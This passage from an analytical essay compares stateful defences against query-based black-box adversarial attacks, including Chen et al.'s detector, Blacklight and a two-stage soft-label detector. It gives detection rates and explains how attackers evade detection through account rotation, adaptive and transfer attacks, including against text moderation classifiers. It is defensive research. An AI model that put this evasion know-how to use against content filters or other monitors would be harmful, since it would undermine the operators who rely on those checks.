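The number of accounts an attacker loses therefore depends heavily on how many queries the attack needs. If the defence caught newer attacks just as quickly, an attacker using ADBA-md, which averages 198 to 686 queries, would lose roughly 4 to 13 accounts. DPAttack's successful attacks on commercial services took about 20 queries, so the attacker would lose none. These are my estimates, and they apply a CIFAR-10 result to attacks on larger images, but I would not quote the figure of 200 accounts for a present-day attacker.

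Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to evade their own defence. The most effective one succeeded on 76% of images and triggered 97 detections on average, about a third as many as the ordinary Boundary Attack.

### Storage, privacy and false alarms

At Google's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, one user could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. Storing the encodings of those queries would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost the operator about $0.14 a month. An attacker with one account who wanted to avoid every detection would pay about $1,500 in query fees for one adversarial example, compared with $20 without the defence.

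The effect on privacy is harder to quantify. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a risk. An encoding holds less detail than the picture, but it is designed to preserve what the picture shows, so a leaked history of encodings could still reveal some of what users submitted.

The false positive rate of 0.1% is fifty times lower than the 5% accepted for some single-input detectors, but it was measured on a stream of unrelated photographs. Real users often send similar images, such as bursts of holiday pictures or frames from the same video. A false alarm also does more harm here than in the earlier examples, because the service closes the account instead of only flagging one image.

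### Attacks that send few queries or none

Chen and colleagues say their defence can't detect transfer attacks, because the attacker searches for adversarial examples without querying the target classifier. They suggest combining the defence with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated against several other networks.

In their test, retraining the network cut the success rate of transferred FGSM examples from 73.8% to 14.4%, and of untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples from 59.1% to 16.4%. It also raised the error rate on normal images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The query defence still worked on the retrained network, where the Boundary Attack succeeded on 95% of images but triggered an average of 391 detections.

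### Blacklight: one history for all accounts

Under the 2019 defence, a ban is meant to end the attack, but the attacker can continue from another account with everything learned so far. When Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the defence flagged only 1.0% of the Boundary Attack's queries, and 82% of the attacks succeeded. The defence's design limits the share it can flag. If each account can store 50 queries before the first alarm, the service can flag at most one query in 51.

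Their own system, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts and refuses to answer if it finds a match. Comparing whole images would be too slow, so Blacklight reduces each one to a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values to steps of 50 brightness levels, so that small perturbations mostly disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image and, at each position, uses a one-way hash function to turn the values into a number that can't feasibly be reversed. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 of these numbers, and Blacklight keeps the 50 smallest. If more than 25 of them match one earlier fingerprint, it flags the query.

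| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Queries before first detection | Share of queries flagged | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 28 | 68.8% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 96.4% | 0% |

Fewer than 0.1% of normal test images triggered an alarm. Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries, but most went unanswered, so the search made no progress. Storing the fingerprints of a million queries takes about two gigabytes. If the database leaks, fingerprints should reveal less than encodings would.

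Blacklight, too, is less reliable against very short attacks. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced subset of the queries from real attacks. With 100 queries left, Blacklight detected 90% of the Boundary Attacks, and with ten it detected 48%.

The number of matches required for an alarm is also a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. When Li and colleagues let the attacker make much larger changes (0.2 instead of 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range), Blacklight detected only 40% of the Boundary Attacks. Requiring 15 matches instead of 25 raised the detection rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 0.74%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general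 class of such defences, which shows that the trade-off is not only due to poor tuning.

### Adaptive attacks

Blacklight's developers tried several countermeasures against it and reported that it withstood them. However, other researchers reported in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that adaptive versions of common black-box attacks raised the success rate against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a reasonable number of queries. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Azad, Rice and colleagues (2026) also found weaknesses in newer defences that were supposed to be 100% robust, some shared and some specific to one system.

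The zeros in the table above are therefore results for attackers who took no account of Blacklight.

The 2026 tests of *GuidedRay* on defended networks used adversarial training and TRADES, which change the classifier and keep no record of queries, so they don't show whether a query history would stop a current attack. GuidedRay's success rate was 5.7% under both defences. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its successful attacks took 1,628 queries on average. Many of those queries must have been close to one another, which would have given a stateful detector ample evidence of an attack, but nobody has reported testing one against GuidedRay.

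### Scores that drift (June 2026)

Any defence based on similarity struggles with security cameras, because successive frames are nearly identical. To address this, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test that uses the classifier's confidence scores, which the operator can always see, even if users get only labels.

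The first stage groups similar queries much as Blacklight does, but with coarser rounding and more randomness, which makes the comparison harder to predict. Once a group has 15 members, the second stage follows, from query to query, the score of the class predicted for the group's first image. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift, for example from 0.95 to 0.91 to 0.86. In a series of camera frames, the score should only jitter. The Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical check for dependence between successive values, distinguishes drift from jitter.

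Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each of 20 attacks among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. For the Boundary Attack, the table gives the share of attack queries detected, followed by the false positive rate:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100% / 28% | 83% / 49% |
| Blacklight, retuned for this test | 73% / 0% | 42% / 0% |
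| Two-stage detector | 100% / 0% | 98% / 9% |

The stills made up 29% of the normal images, so Blacklight's 28% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is about what it would get by flagging nearly all the stills. The two-stage detector is clearly better on this mixture. The false positive rate of at most 6% given in its paper's abstract is the ImageNet average over five attacks. A rate of 9% would still mean a lot of false alarms for a busy service.

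This test has a weakness because Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills. Shuffling destroys any gradual change from one frame to the next, which is what the second stage checks for. In a smaller test with successive stills, the detector flagged none of 100 sequences, while Blacklight's default settings flagged 96 to 100. That is reassuring for the cameras they used, but I still want to see the detector tested on a scene where something slowly enters the picture and makes the score drift without an attack.

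Their detector also resisted the adaptive method from 2023, which failed on all 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. With only 20 images, though, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The same method succeeded against Blacklight on 35% to 55% of ImageNet images and on no CIFAR-10 images, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report of almost 100% on several datasets. Lee and colleagues may have used a weaker version of it.

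The detector may also be too slow to identify an attack as short as DPAttack's before it ends. It needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and about 45 on ImageNet.

### Would it work for PWWS and TextBugger?

Attacks on text classifiers should be even easier to detect from their queries. To attack a 200-word review, PWWS sends about 1,200 queries before it replaces anything, and each shares at least 199 words with the original. TextBugger's single-sentence queries have little in common, but 19 of its 23 queries in the earlier three-sentence example were near-copies of the original review.

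Chen and colleagues tested only images. They warn that their defence may fail when a service returns scores, and they found an attack that got past it in that setting. PWWS and TextBugger both need scores. However, the attack that Chen and colleagues found exploited how an image classifier's scores change as pixel values vary continuously, so it has no direct counterpart for words.

The only test on text used a later version of Blacklight, built by its developers, that replaces each word with its vector, then rounds and hashes the numbers as it would pixel values. On IMDB reviews it detected every TextBugger attack by the second query and flagged 99.7% of the attack's queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. No attack succeeded, whereas 86% did without the defence. The results for TextFooler, a synonym attack like PWWS, were the same, except that it succeeded every time without the defence.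 The test did not include PWWS, but I see no reason its queries would be harder to detect.

Attacks that search on a model other than the target also escape this kind of detection. TDOA, for instance, needs only one query to the target per altered text once the attacker has trained a substitute model.

False alarms could be more common in practice than the 0.49% measured on IMDB reviews, which are separate texts by people who weren't trying to get past a filter. When a moderation system rejects someone's comment, that person may well change a word and try again, several times. Those queries look like TextBugger's, and the scores probably drift in the same direction, so the second stage that Lee and colleagues added for camera frames might not distinguish them from an attack.
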